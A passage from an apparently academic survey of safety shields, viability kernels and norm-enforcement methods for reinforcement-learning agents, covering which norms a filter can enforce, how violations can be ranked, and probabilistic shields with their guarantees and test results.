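In the corridor, both orders give the same region but not the same allowed actions. If the agent had to choose its move before hearing whether the alarm had sounded in that round, it would have to move left every time it was in cell 3, because staying might waste the first of its three moves. In cell 2 it could not move right, because it might arrive in cell 3 with only two moves left. An agent that started at the exit would therefore never get beyond cell 2. The equivalence between winning region and kernel therefore holds when both calculations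 use the same order of choices. Both fields use both orders. For example, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) lets the agent choose first, as in the previous section.

The two sets are the same, so the earlier argument about kernels also applies to shields. Blocking every action not on the list is enough to prevent a violation forever.

### Differences in practice

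Kernel calculations usually begin with limits on physical quantities, such as a distance that must not fall below zero, while shields begin with a rule written in temporal logic. If a norm concerns the order of events, an engineer calculating a kernel has to notice what information the state is missing and add it, as with the timer for the tank's valve. For a shield, the translation from temporal logic adds this information automatically.

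Cano and colleagues show how much memory a shield needs to enforce one family of rules. A car's passengers may need limits on its speed, its acceleration and how abruptly the acceleration changes. If the state records only position, checking a speed limit takes two successive positions, checking an acceleration limit takes three, and checking a limit on the kth derivative takes k + 1. They prove that a shield for a limit on the kth derivative needs to store only the last k positions, because the candidate next position supplies the remaining one, and that storing fewer is not enough in general. In the proof that fewer is not enough, the environment reveals one bit, the agent passes through k − 1 cells that look alike, and it must then repeat the bit, which a shield with a shorter memory no longer stores.

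#### Finite and continuous states

The standard shield construction requires finitely many states and discrete time steps, whereas viability theory was developed for continuous quantities. This difference lies mostly in the algorithms. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) defines safety games whose states may be real numbers, as long as a program can represent infinite sets of states with formulas. Conversely, the grids used to compute viability kernels make a continuous problem finite.

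*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that a kernel computed on a finite grid can include unsafe states. Because a real car is almost never exactly on a grid point, Liniger and Lygeros treated its distance from the nearest one as a disturbance chosen by an opponent, and solved the resulting game. For their simplified model of the car, the method guarantees that from every state in the cell around a safe grid point, some control brings the car to another such cell.

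#### What the model must contain

Neither method needs probabilities or rewards. A kernel needs equations of motion and a range for the disturbance, and a shield needs a list of what may follow each action. A shield's model can often be very coarse. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car drives around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield's only input is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away. Computing this shield took two seconds. Because the model is so coarse, the shield has to treat a wall 10 pixels away like one 50 pixels away.

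A shield also needs a reliable source for every proposition in its rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' agent steered a submarine in the computer game *Seaquest* using only screen images. To enforce a rule about surfacing before the oxygen ran out, the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a physical machine has no such access. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

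#### Computing cost

Once the game is built, finding the winning region takes time proportional to the game's size, because when the program removes a state, it needs to revisit only the states that can lead to it, and it can delete each action from each state at most once. But each added variable multiplies the game's size, as it does for a kernel's grid, and the rule's automaton multiplies it further. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

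Liniger and Lygeros used a grid of 157 million points for a track 37 centimetres wide. The ordinary viability kernel took 12 hours to compute, and the version that allows for grid error took 110 hours. Their path planner then took about one millisecond for a typical decision, compared with 44 milliseconds without a kernel, because it could use the kernel to discard most candidate paths early.

Solving a problem in stages also helps. Cano and colleagues tested a vehicle on a grid of 21 by 21 cells with limits on the first five derivatives of its position. Computing the shield by translating the problem directly into a game took 53 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes of memory. When they solved the lower derivatives first and discarded every history in which the game was already lost, computing the same shield took 2.5 seconds and 0.13 gigabytes.

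Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm gives an exact answer in every case. They avoid computing the whole region by working backwards only from failures that a particular trained controller might reach. One of their controllers steered a simulated car past two obstacles without a collision in 1,000 trial runs, but a verification program could not rule out a collision. The procedure changed the steering in 39 small regions of the state space, and the controller then passed verification. This took 42 seconds, but unlike a winning region, which covers every agent, the result applies only to that controller.

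*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), describes a shield that is computed while the agent runs instead of in advance. As the agent moves toward its next decision, the shield checks the actions that will be available there. The check covers only a fixed number of steps, so the agent may still reach a state where every action is dangerous.

#### Outside the safe region

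Suppose somebody pushes the agent from cell 3 to cell 5, an event the model does not include. If the alarm is silent, every move still leads to a state outside the winning region, so the shield's list is empty. The safety value function from the previous section would still rank the moves. If the margin counts how many moves late the agent would be, cell 5 has a value of −2, and moving left improves it. The automaton cannot rank the moves this way, because arriving one move late and never arriving both lead to "failed".

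A designer therefore has to give a shield a separate fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) constructs a strategy that wins from every state in the winning region. Outside that region, the strategy chooses moves that succeed if the environment cooperates. In the corridor, such a strategy would move the agent left from cell 5, and after two silent rounds the agent would return to the winning region.

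### The two guarantees, and why they need zero risk

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shields they compute. The first is correctness, which means that every trace the agent, the shield and the environment produce together satisfies the rule, whatever the agent tries to do, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof assumes that the agent starts in the winning region and that the environment stays within the abstraction. If the environment departs from the abstraction, the game counts as won from then on, so the proof no longer guarantees that the rule will be satisfied.

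The second property is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. For any move the shield blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives every permitted next event a positive probability. In the corridor, this could be an alarm that sounds in each round with probability ½. The blocked move leads to a losing state, from which some finite sequence of events forces a violation. That sequence has a positive probability in the constructed environment, so the agent could not remove the risk later. A shield that allowed the move would therefore not be correct for every environment that fits the abstraction.

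The guarantee holds only relative to the abstraction, which may include events that never occur in reality. It also requires the complete winning region. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), which extends shields to rules about numbers, notes that designers usually don't use the most permissive shield because computing it takes too many resources or does not finish.

Heck and colleagues restate the two properties in terms of whole policies. A shield is safe if it turns every policy into a safe one, and permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. Both properties hold when "safe" means that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. A policy's total risk is then zero only if its risk is zero in every situation it might reach. A single step from cell 3 to cell 4 makes the total risk positive, even if the agent would return at once and the alarm sounds only once in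 a million rounds. A policy that includes this step is therefore unsafe, so blocking the step does not change any safe policy. The shield can decide whether to block each action without information about what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

That independence disappears once the norm tolerates some risk. If the rule allowed a 5 per cent chance of violation, the agent could take that risk in cell 4 or in some other situation. To decide whether to permit the step, the shield would need information about how much risk the agent would have taken in situations that did not arise. Heck and colleagues prove that for every tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield is both safe and permissive.

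## Theory: which norms can be enforced by blocking actions

A shield can enforce the corridor rule because the deadline makes that rule a safety property. Computer security researchers have worked out more generally which norms a filter can enforce by blocking actions, assuming the agent can always stop. If norms conflict, or if the agent starts in an unviable state, stopping may break a norm, and the filter then has to choose between violations.

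### Violations that a finite trace can reveal

A finite trace is a bad prefix if every continuation of it violates the norm, and a good prefix if at least one continuation complies. A norm is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. For example, "Never transfer more than €100 a day to the same recipient" is a safety property, because the trace up to and including the transfer that takes a recipient's daily total past €100 is a bad prefix.

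A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, as in "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment". Any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy the property, because the required event may come later. An agent can violate the payment rule only by going on forever without confirming some payment, so an observer can't establish the violation at any step.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a running program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they must decide from what has happened so far, and that never rules out later compliance with a liveness property. Schneider also noted that they cannot enforce some safety properties.

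### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) studies which norms a filter can enforce on language-model agents that send email, move money and edit files. The filter is a gate that receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. Nobody can undo an action that the gate has allowed.

Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals can get a bad prefix past it, and transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if the agent's proposals comply with the norm throughout. Ray proves that, for any norm that at least one trace satisfies, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the norm is a safety property and the gate can recognise the norm's good prefixes. To do so, the gate adds each proposed action to the record of past actions and blocks the action if the result is not a good prefix.

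A gate that is both sound and transparent can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a norm is not a safety property. Then some trace violates it even though every finite beginning of that trace is a good prefix, meaning that it also begins some lawful trace. A transparent gate has to allow an action if the record including that action is a good prefix, so it allows every action in the violating trace and is not sound.

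The second condition is that the gate must store enough information about the past and be able to determine whether an action would violate the norm. To enforce a daily cap on transfers, a gate needs a running total for each recipient and day. To enforce "send nothing after the user withdraws access", it needs to record only whether the user has done so. "Never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list" is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data. The theorem assumes that such judgments are correct, and Ray analyses fallible judges separately. For some safety properties, no gate could always have the answer. One such property is "never send anyone a program that runs forever", because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

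In this model, a blocked action has no effect, so the gate can always keep the record lawful by blocking everything from then on. An agent therefore cannot reach a state where a violation is unavoidable, and checking one action at a time is enough. The water tank is different because water keeps flowing while the controller waits. Ray notes that the theorem does not cover the side effects of blocking, such as delays and repeated attempts.

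### Payments, confirmations and deadlines

Ray uses the payment norm to show that a gate cannot enforce every norm without interfering with lawful behaviour. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it is not transparent, because the agent may have been going to pay and then confirm. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may send emails forever and never confirm. The gate could replace one of those emails with a confirmation, but whichever email it replaces, the agent might have been about to confirm next, and the gate would again have changed lawful behaviour.

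A monitor that can hold actions back does better. It keeps the payment in a buffer until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releases both. Theorists call this kind of monitor an edit automaton. This doesn't work if the payment has to go out at once, or if the confirmation must quote a receipt number that exists only after the payment.

Now suppose the confirmation must be one of the three actions after the payment. This is a safety property, because a payment followed by three other actions is a bad prefix. The gate lets the agent take two other actions and then allows only the confirmation. If the agent keeps refusing to confirm, the gate blocks everything else it proposes. Blocked proposals do not count as actions, so the agent never breaks the norm as written. But the payment is never confirmed, which is probably not what the norm's author wanted.

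Most real deadlines run on a clock, which a gate cannot stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed, so it can enforce this rule.
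- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. If three ticks have passed without a delivery, the trace is still lawful. A fourth tick completes the violation, and the monitor cannot block it. This rule is a safety property that the monitor cannot enforce.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a norm exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating trace must have a bad prefix that ends in an event the monitor can prevent, a program must be able to decide which finite traces are good prefixes, and the norm must not be broken before anything has happened. A program can always check whether a norm is enforceable if a finite automaton describes the norm, but no program can do this for every norm that needs an unlimited stack as memory.

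A filter that can take actions as well as block them can wait until the last moment and then make the delivery itself. This doesn't affect agents that comply, because an agent that has not delivered by then is about to break the rule. The corridor shield does something similar when it leaves the agent only the move towards the exit.

If the delivery depends on somebody else, the filter has to act earlier and refuse the request. Accepting it would lead outside the viability kernel, because the other party might never deliver. Basin and colleagues would not count this as enforcement, because their monitor must never stop a trace that would have turned out lawful, and the filter also refuses requests that would have led to a delivery in time. A worst-case filter drops that requirement, so it can enforce norms that their monitor cannot.

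### When every available action breaks a norm

In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) defines a normative deadlock as a state in which every action violates a norm. Neufeld describes a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads only to a private road. Once there, the car can either trespass or reverse illegally. A filter with a complete map and a complete list of norms would have kept the car out of the street. Deadlock can still occur if the map is incomplete, if the road's owner closes it while the car is on its way, or if two norms require opposite things from the start.

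In a deadlock, as in the corridor outside the winning region, a shield allows no actions. Choosing between violations requires a way to compare them.

#### The Normative Supervisor

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds to ordinary logic an operator O, meaning "it is obligatory that". A prohibition of p is written O(¬p). O(p) and ¬p can both be true, in which case the obligation is violated. By contrast, only lawful traces satisfy a shield's temporal-logic formula, and if two norms conflict, no trace satisfies the formula that combines them.

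*Defeasible* deontic logic allows for exceptions. A strict rule, such as "sparrows are birds", always applies, while a defeasible rule, such as "birds fly", applies unless something overrides it, as when the bird is a penguin. If two rules conflict, a stated order of priority determines which one applies. Other rules specify that one thing counts as another, for instance that opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy.

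The Normative Supervisor is a filter built on this logic. At each step, it translates the current state and a candidate action into facts, from which a theorem prover derives the obligations that hold, and it does this separately for each action. Neufeld counts an obligation as violated if the prover can derive it but cannot derive that the agent fulfils it. The agent can then choose only from the actions with no violations or, if every action has violations, from those with the fewest.

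#### Duties that arise from a violation

Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after an agent has broken another norm. The standard example in philosophy is that nobody may kill, but anyone who does kill must do it gently.

Neufeld tests such a duty in a simple computer game. A merchant crosses a map, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by giving up its goods. A "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in a dangerous area, it must negotiate. The map forces it through one such area.

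Let d mean that the merchant is in a dangerous area, a that bandits are attacking, and u that the merchant unloads its goods. A shield would start from the formula

G(¬d) ∧ G((d ∧ a) → u)

If the first half holds, d is never true, so the second half holds automatically. The formula is therefore equivalent to G(¬d), which doesn't include the duty to negotiate. A filter that only forbids violations treats a merchant that fights and one that negotiates alike, since both have already violated the formula. The Supervisor counts two violations for fighting and one for unloading, so it makes the merchant unload.

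However, the Supervisor checks only the present action, so it would not keep the car out of the one-way street. Neufeld therefore also uses violations as penalties during training, which teaches the agent to expect them. The trained merchant first picks the actions that lead to the fewest violations over time, with later violations counting for less. Among these, it picks those with the fewest violations now, and it uses profit only to choose among the actions that remain.

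On a map with four dangerous areas, this merchant entered the second because the way around it led through two more. The Supervisor alone would have sent the merchant around, since that step was lawful. The merchant commits one avoidable violation to prevent two later ones, a choice that some moral philosophers would reject.

Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld calculated all the violation counts in advance, which took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 rounds of the game then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds.

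#### Emergency plans

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) presents a method for applying a new norm to an agent that has already been trained. The method assigns a penalty to each violation and searches for a policy that minimises the total future penalty in the worst case. If several policies tie, it chooses the one closest to what the agent learned to prefer. The minimum total is zero from any state in the viability kernel and positive from any state outside it, where the method can still rank the options.

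Solving this for the whole future takes too much computation, so the method plans a fixed number of steps ahead and then plans again. It uses answer set programming, in which a problem is written as logical rules and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. The solver can break "weak" rules, but each violation adds a penalty, and the solver minimises the total. One part of the program generates a sequence of actions, and another checks the sequence against everything the environment might do.

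One test is a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a target. The agent learned only to reach the target quickly, and the new norm forbids it to step on plants or frogs. Adam and Eiter ran the game on 100-by-100 grids. The table gives the average number of kills per run and the computing time per step when the planner considers the area within five cells of the agent.

| Steps planned ahead | Plants killed (no frogs on the grid) | Time per step | Plants and frogs killed (moving frogs) | Time per step |
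|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 11.2 | – | 6.8 | – |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s | 3.0 | 0.42 s |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.27 s | 2.6 | 0.51 s |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.7 | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.7 | 6.5 s |

Adam and Eiter point out that the Supervisor is equivalent to their method with one step of planning. Planning six steps ahead instead of one saves more than half of the plants that an agent would otherwise kill, probably because the agent avoids places where it would have to trample something to continue. When the frogs move, the planner has to evaluate many possible futures, and the last two steps of look-ahead add five seconds per move without saving any more animals or plants overall.

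Their second test uses *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. In the largest maze, the agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game without a planner, 0.09 with one step of planning and 0.03 with six. Its win rate was 81 per cent without a planner, 78 with one step and 88 with six, although its average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212.

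In a third test, the agent managed the memory of a network router. One norm forbade it to delete high-priority content too soon. The planner eliminated violations of this norm in four of the five scenarios. In the other, they fell only from 95 to 88, because so many requests for high-priority content filled the memory that the agent had to delete some of that content early.

#### Restraining bolts

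The Supervisor and the emergency planner correct actions while the agent runs, whereas a restraining bolt (named after the *Star Wars* device that makes robots obey) changes what the agent learns. It attaches extra rewards to temporal-logic formulas and tracks each formula with a rule automaton of the kind that shields use.

The original restraining bolts rewarded compliance. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that an agent can collect these rewards by wasting time, because it also complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition does not apply. In one small version of the merchant game, no reward for leaving trees alone works, because it would have to exceed 103 to outweigh the value of the wood but stay below 60 to keep the merchant from lingering among the bandits to earn more of it.

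Their *normative* restraining bolt punishes violations instead. Each norm has its own penalty, so the agent still has a reason to fulfill a duty that arises from a violation. With a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate there, the pacifist merchant gave up its goods in the area it could not avoid and stayed out of the next one. The automaton resets after each violation. Without the reset, the punishment would have continued after the first violation whether or not the merchant entered the second area, so it would have had no reason to stay out. Unlike the Supervisor, bolts can also handle deadlines, such as reaching the market before sunset.

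Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), they instead calculated the penalties from an order of priority among the norms. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each norm is a separate goal. They prove that the best policy under the calculated penalties minimizes expected violations of the most important norm, then of the next norm as far as the first allows. As in their earlier method, violations count for less the later they occur.

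In their test of conflicting norms, reaching the market before sunset took priority over avoiding danger, and every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. The merchant crossed that area and avoided a second, more profitable one. When avoiding danger was the only norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The less important norm can have the larger penalty because each penalty has to reflect the norm's importance and also outweigh whatever the merchant would gain by breaking it. Computing the two penalties on this small map took about two and a half hours.

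#### Larger problems and the choice of penalties

That calculation is not feasible for *Pac-Man*. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead trained neural networks with 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms. Under the vegan norm, the number of ghosts eaten per game fell from 3.6 to 0.005 with one of their two learning algorithms, which they compare with 0.19 for emergency plans at a similar win rate. Unlike the bolt, the planner needs a model of the game, but it can enforce a new norm without retraining the agent. Adam and Eiter propose using it until a retrained agent is ready.

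Neufeld and colleagues also tested a conflict between the vegan norm and a higher-priority "hungry" norm, which required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. The better algorithm broke the hungry norm in 3.6 per cent of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost that the hungry norm requires. The other algorithm broke the hungry norm in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. When a further norm required the agent to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost, both algorithms almost always complied.

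These agents received a prepared description of the game. When agents had to learn from screen images instead, training failed for the conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to delay, since the penalty for not eating a ghost in time comes long after the choices that caused it. Penalties are therefore least reliable for the actions that a viability kernel is meant to catch. Even a well-trained bolt does not block actions, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will take the lawful action when one exists. A designer could combine the methods by using a shield when it leaves an action available and a ranking of violations when it does not.

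The ranking is open to dispute. Counting violations treats trespassing and hitting a pedestrian as equal, and penalties require somebody to decide how much worse one is than the other. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a bolt that permits violations when the values behind the norms justify them, so somebody has to specify those values as well.

A strict order of priority avoids such weighing, but Neufeld and colleagues object that it can make an agent useless. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because any trip risks a collision. They therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a slight increase in violations of a more important one.

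## Theory: violations that are likely but not certain

The shields described so far would also keep the self-driving car in its garage, because on a public road some possible sequence of events could always force a violation. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensor and actuator failures, which are rare but can be catastrophic. A model that omits these failures understates the risk. If the model instead allows a failure at any step, there may be no state from which the agent is certain to comply, in which case no zero-risk shield exists.

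A shield that permits no risk may block nearly all of an agent's actions, even when the agent could avoid all risk. Heck and colleagues tested such a shield on a simulated agent in a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that pursued only reward fell into the pit in 12.5 per cent of runs. The shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices, or one step per 50-step run, probably because the agent kept proposing the same risky move.

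A designer can instead limit the probability of a violation to, for example, 5 per cent. The limit needs a time frame. If a part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is over 99.99 per cent, so a limit that covers all future time is almost as strict as a ban on risk. Könighofer and colleagues therefore count only violations within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

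In a simulation, a drone delivered packages past buildings in gusty wind. With a zero-risk shield, it learned to fly the long way round. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. With either of these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or with none.

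### The δ-shield, and how small risks add up

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. They published a later version as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). For each action a in the present state, a program computes r(a), the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve after taking a. Let r* be the smallest of these values. The δ-shield allows a if

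δ · r(a) ≤ r*

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest. A δ of 1 leaves only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move.

The comparison leaves out the overall limit. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, the safest first action carries a risk of 5 per cent and another carries a risk of 10 per cent. With a δ of 0.5, the shield allows the second action, although no later choice can bring the agent back within the limit. The shield can also be too strict. If the safest action carries no risk, r* is 0, and for any δ above zero the shield blocks every risky action, however small the risk. An additive version avoids this by allowing actions whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by no more than a fixed amount.

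Both versions also let risks accumulate, because r(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent takes three steps. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut, which has a 10 per cent chance of causing a violation, or a detour, which carries no risk. The third step carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. The total risk is therefore 10 per cent with two detours, 19 per cent with one shortcut and 27.1 per cent with two shortcuts.

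Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and δ is 0.5. At the first step, the lowest risk after a shortcut is 19 per cent, which is less than twice the 10 per cent after a detour, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the agent gets through, the risks are the same at the second step, and the shield allows another shortcut. An agent that takes both shortcuts exceeds the limit, even though the shield allowed each one.

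Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. They considered evaluating each action as if the agent would make the worst possible choices afterwards, but such a shield can block every action. Könighofer and colleagues let risk accumulate in their own shields, because a shield that counts past risks penalises an agent for dangers it has already survived. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk, to keep the computation manageable. Its shield allows every action that keeps the chance of staying safe over the horizon above a set level. If no action does, it allows those close to the safest.

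A shield can also miss a violation that becomes unavoidable early but happens beyond its horizon. Jansen and colleagues tested a δ-shield with a ten-step horizon on *Pac-Man*. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of its training games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won with or without the shield. Ten steps was too short a horizon to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

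### Why no shield can be both safe and permissive

A shield could prevent the second shortcut by recording the first. This works because only one path in the example continues. If chance can send the agent along different paths, no record of the past is enough.

Heck and colleagues prove this with a model of five states. In the starting state, the agent's only action leads to one of two states, heads or tails, with equal probability. In both, the agent can choose a safe action, which ends the run without a violation, or a fatal action, which ends it with one. These two endings are the remaining states. Let the limit be 50 per cent.

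| Agent | After heads | After tails | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | safe action | safe action | 0% |
| Risks heads | fatal action | safe action | 50% |
| Risks tails | safe action | fatal action | 50% |
| Reckless | fatal action | fatal action | 100% |

A permissive shield leaves every policy within the limit unchanged. One such policy takes the fatal action only after heads, and another takes it only after tails, so the shield must allow the action after either result.

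Suppose the reckless agent uses the same shield. After heads, it has the same history and proposes the same action as the agent that risks only heads. The shield receives the same input, so it allows the fatal action. The same happens after tails. The shield therefore never changes the reckless agent's actions, and the agent is certain to cause a violation, so the shield is not safe. More memory or a faster computer would not help, because the coin is flipped only once in each run.

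The argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. For a limit of 5 per cent, suppose the first step has a 2.5 per cent chance each of causing a violation, leading to the "heads" state and leading to the "tails" state, and otherwise ends the run safely. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states has a total risk of 5 per cent, which is allowed, but taking it in both raises the risk to 7.5 per cent.

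### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that observes only one path has to assume something about the others. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour on the other paths, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

Let Vmin(s) and Vmax(s) be the lowest and highest probabilities of a violation that any policy can produce from state s. Let Qmin(s, d) and Qmax(s, d) be the same probabilities after the agent makes choice d in s, where a choice may assign probabilities to several actions. Let Pₖ be the probability of the observed path up to step k, given the choices along it. Then

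incurred risk = Σₖ Pₖ · (Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) − Vmin(sₖ))

incurred safety = Σₖ Pₖ · (Vmax(sₖ) − Qmax(sₖ, dₖ))

Incurred risk is the total amount by which the agent's choices have raised the lowest risk it can still achieve. Incurred safety is the total amount by which they have reduced the highest risk it could still cause. For a risk limit ν and a run starting in s₀, the optimistic shield allows a choice if incurred risk is at most ν − Vmin(s₀), and the pessimistic shield allows it if incurred safety is at least Vmax(s₀) − ν. When a choice fails a shield's test, that shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

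In the example with the shortcuts, the limit is 0.2, the minimum risk is 0.1 and the maximum risk is 0.271. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour at its first step.

- **Optimistic shield:** The lowest risk still achievable is 0.19 after a shortcut and 0.1 after a detour, an average of 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield allows the choice.
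- **Pessimistic shield:** The highest risk still possible is 0.271 after a shortcut and 0.19 after a detour, an average of 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it refuses the choice.

The pessimistic shield makes the agent take the detour instead. This raises the incurred safety to 0.081, which is more than enough to let the agent take the shortcut at the second step. Its total risk is then 19 per cent.

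The optimistic shield lets this agent exceed the limit if the agent also takes the shortcut at the second step, whatever it did at the first. The incurred risk then rises to 0.0855 if it took a shortcut first and to 0.09 if it took the detour first. Both are below 0.1, so the shield allows the second shortcut in either case, and the total risk is 23.05 per cent. The shield makes this error because it evaluates each path as if the agent would behave perfectly on the other.

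Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never changes a policy that is within the limit, and that the pessimistic shield never lets a policy exceed it. They also prove that each shield has a weaker form of the other's guarantee. The choices the optimistic shield allows along any single path are always consistent with some safe policy, and the pessimistic shield changes a choice only if the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy.

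Neither shield was of much use in tests. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as a zero-risk shield. With the optimistic shield, a simulated drone that moved at random caused a violation in 78 per cent of runs, although the limit was set at 20 per cent.

### Saturated shields

In the coin model, the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action after both heads and tails, but a better shield is possible. It could allow the action after heads only, which keeps the risk at 50 per cent. Allowing the action after tails as well would make the shield unsafe. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe.

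A model can have many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, one such shield allows the fatal action with probability up to p after heads and up to 1 − p after tails. None of these shields is more permissive than any other, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof gives no method for computing one. They build towards one step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program goes through a log of past runs and checks each choice the agent proposed, together with the history that led to it. It adds the choice to the allowed list if even the most dangerous policy that the longer list permits would stay within the risk limit. The order matters because choices of little value can use up the available risk before the program reaches more useful ones.

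The program can also build the shield while the agent is working, but it must wait until the end of a run before adding that run's choices to the actions the shield allows. If it added them immediately in the coin model, then after heads it would allow the fatal action for heads, which is safe as long as the shield blocks the one for tails. After tails, it would do the reverse. The reckless agent would therefore take a fatal action however the coin landed, even though each shield was safe on its own.

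The tests covered the slippery grid, a device that manages its power supply, and drone deliveries on a small and a large map. The table gives results for agents that pursued only reward, with a limit of 20 per cent. Each cell with two figures shows the probability of a violation and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Environment | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Built from logs | Built during use |
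|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% | 6.2%, 87% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% | 19.7%, 73% |

The additive δ-shield broke the limit in two of the four environments because it blocked nothing there, but on the large map it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the shields with a guarantee. Those shields stayed within the limit everywhere and were usually far more permissive than the zero-risk shield.

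Shields built from logs depend on past behaviour that resembles what the agent does next. When the drone on the small map moved at random, a shield built from a million steps of its logs allowed 72 per cent of its choices, no more than the zero-risk shield. A version that uses only the present state, not the history, allowed 81 per cent, probably because it can apply approvals from one run to many others. For the agents that pursued reward, the version without history was usually much stricter.

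The computation was manageable. The largest model had about 87,000 states, every shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But the method requires the exact probability of every transition, which designers rarely have.

### Robust shielding and the violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can be both safe and complete even if the probabilities are uncertain. Their shield receives more information than the shields in the impossibility theorem, so the two results are consistent.

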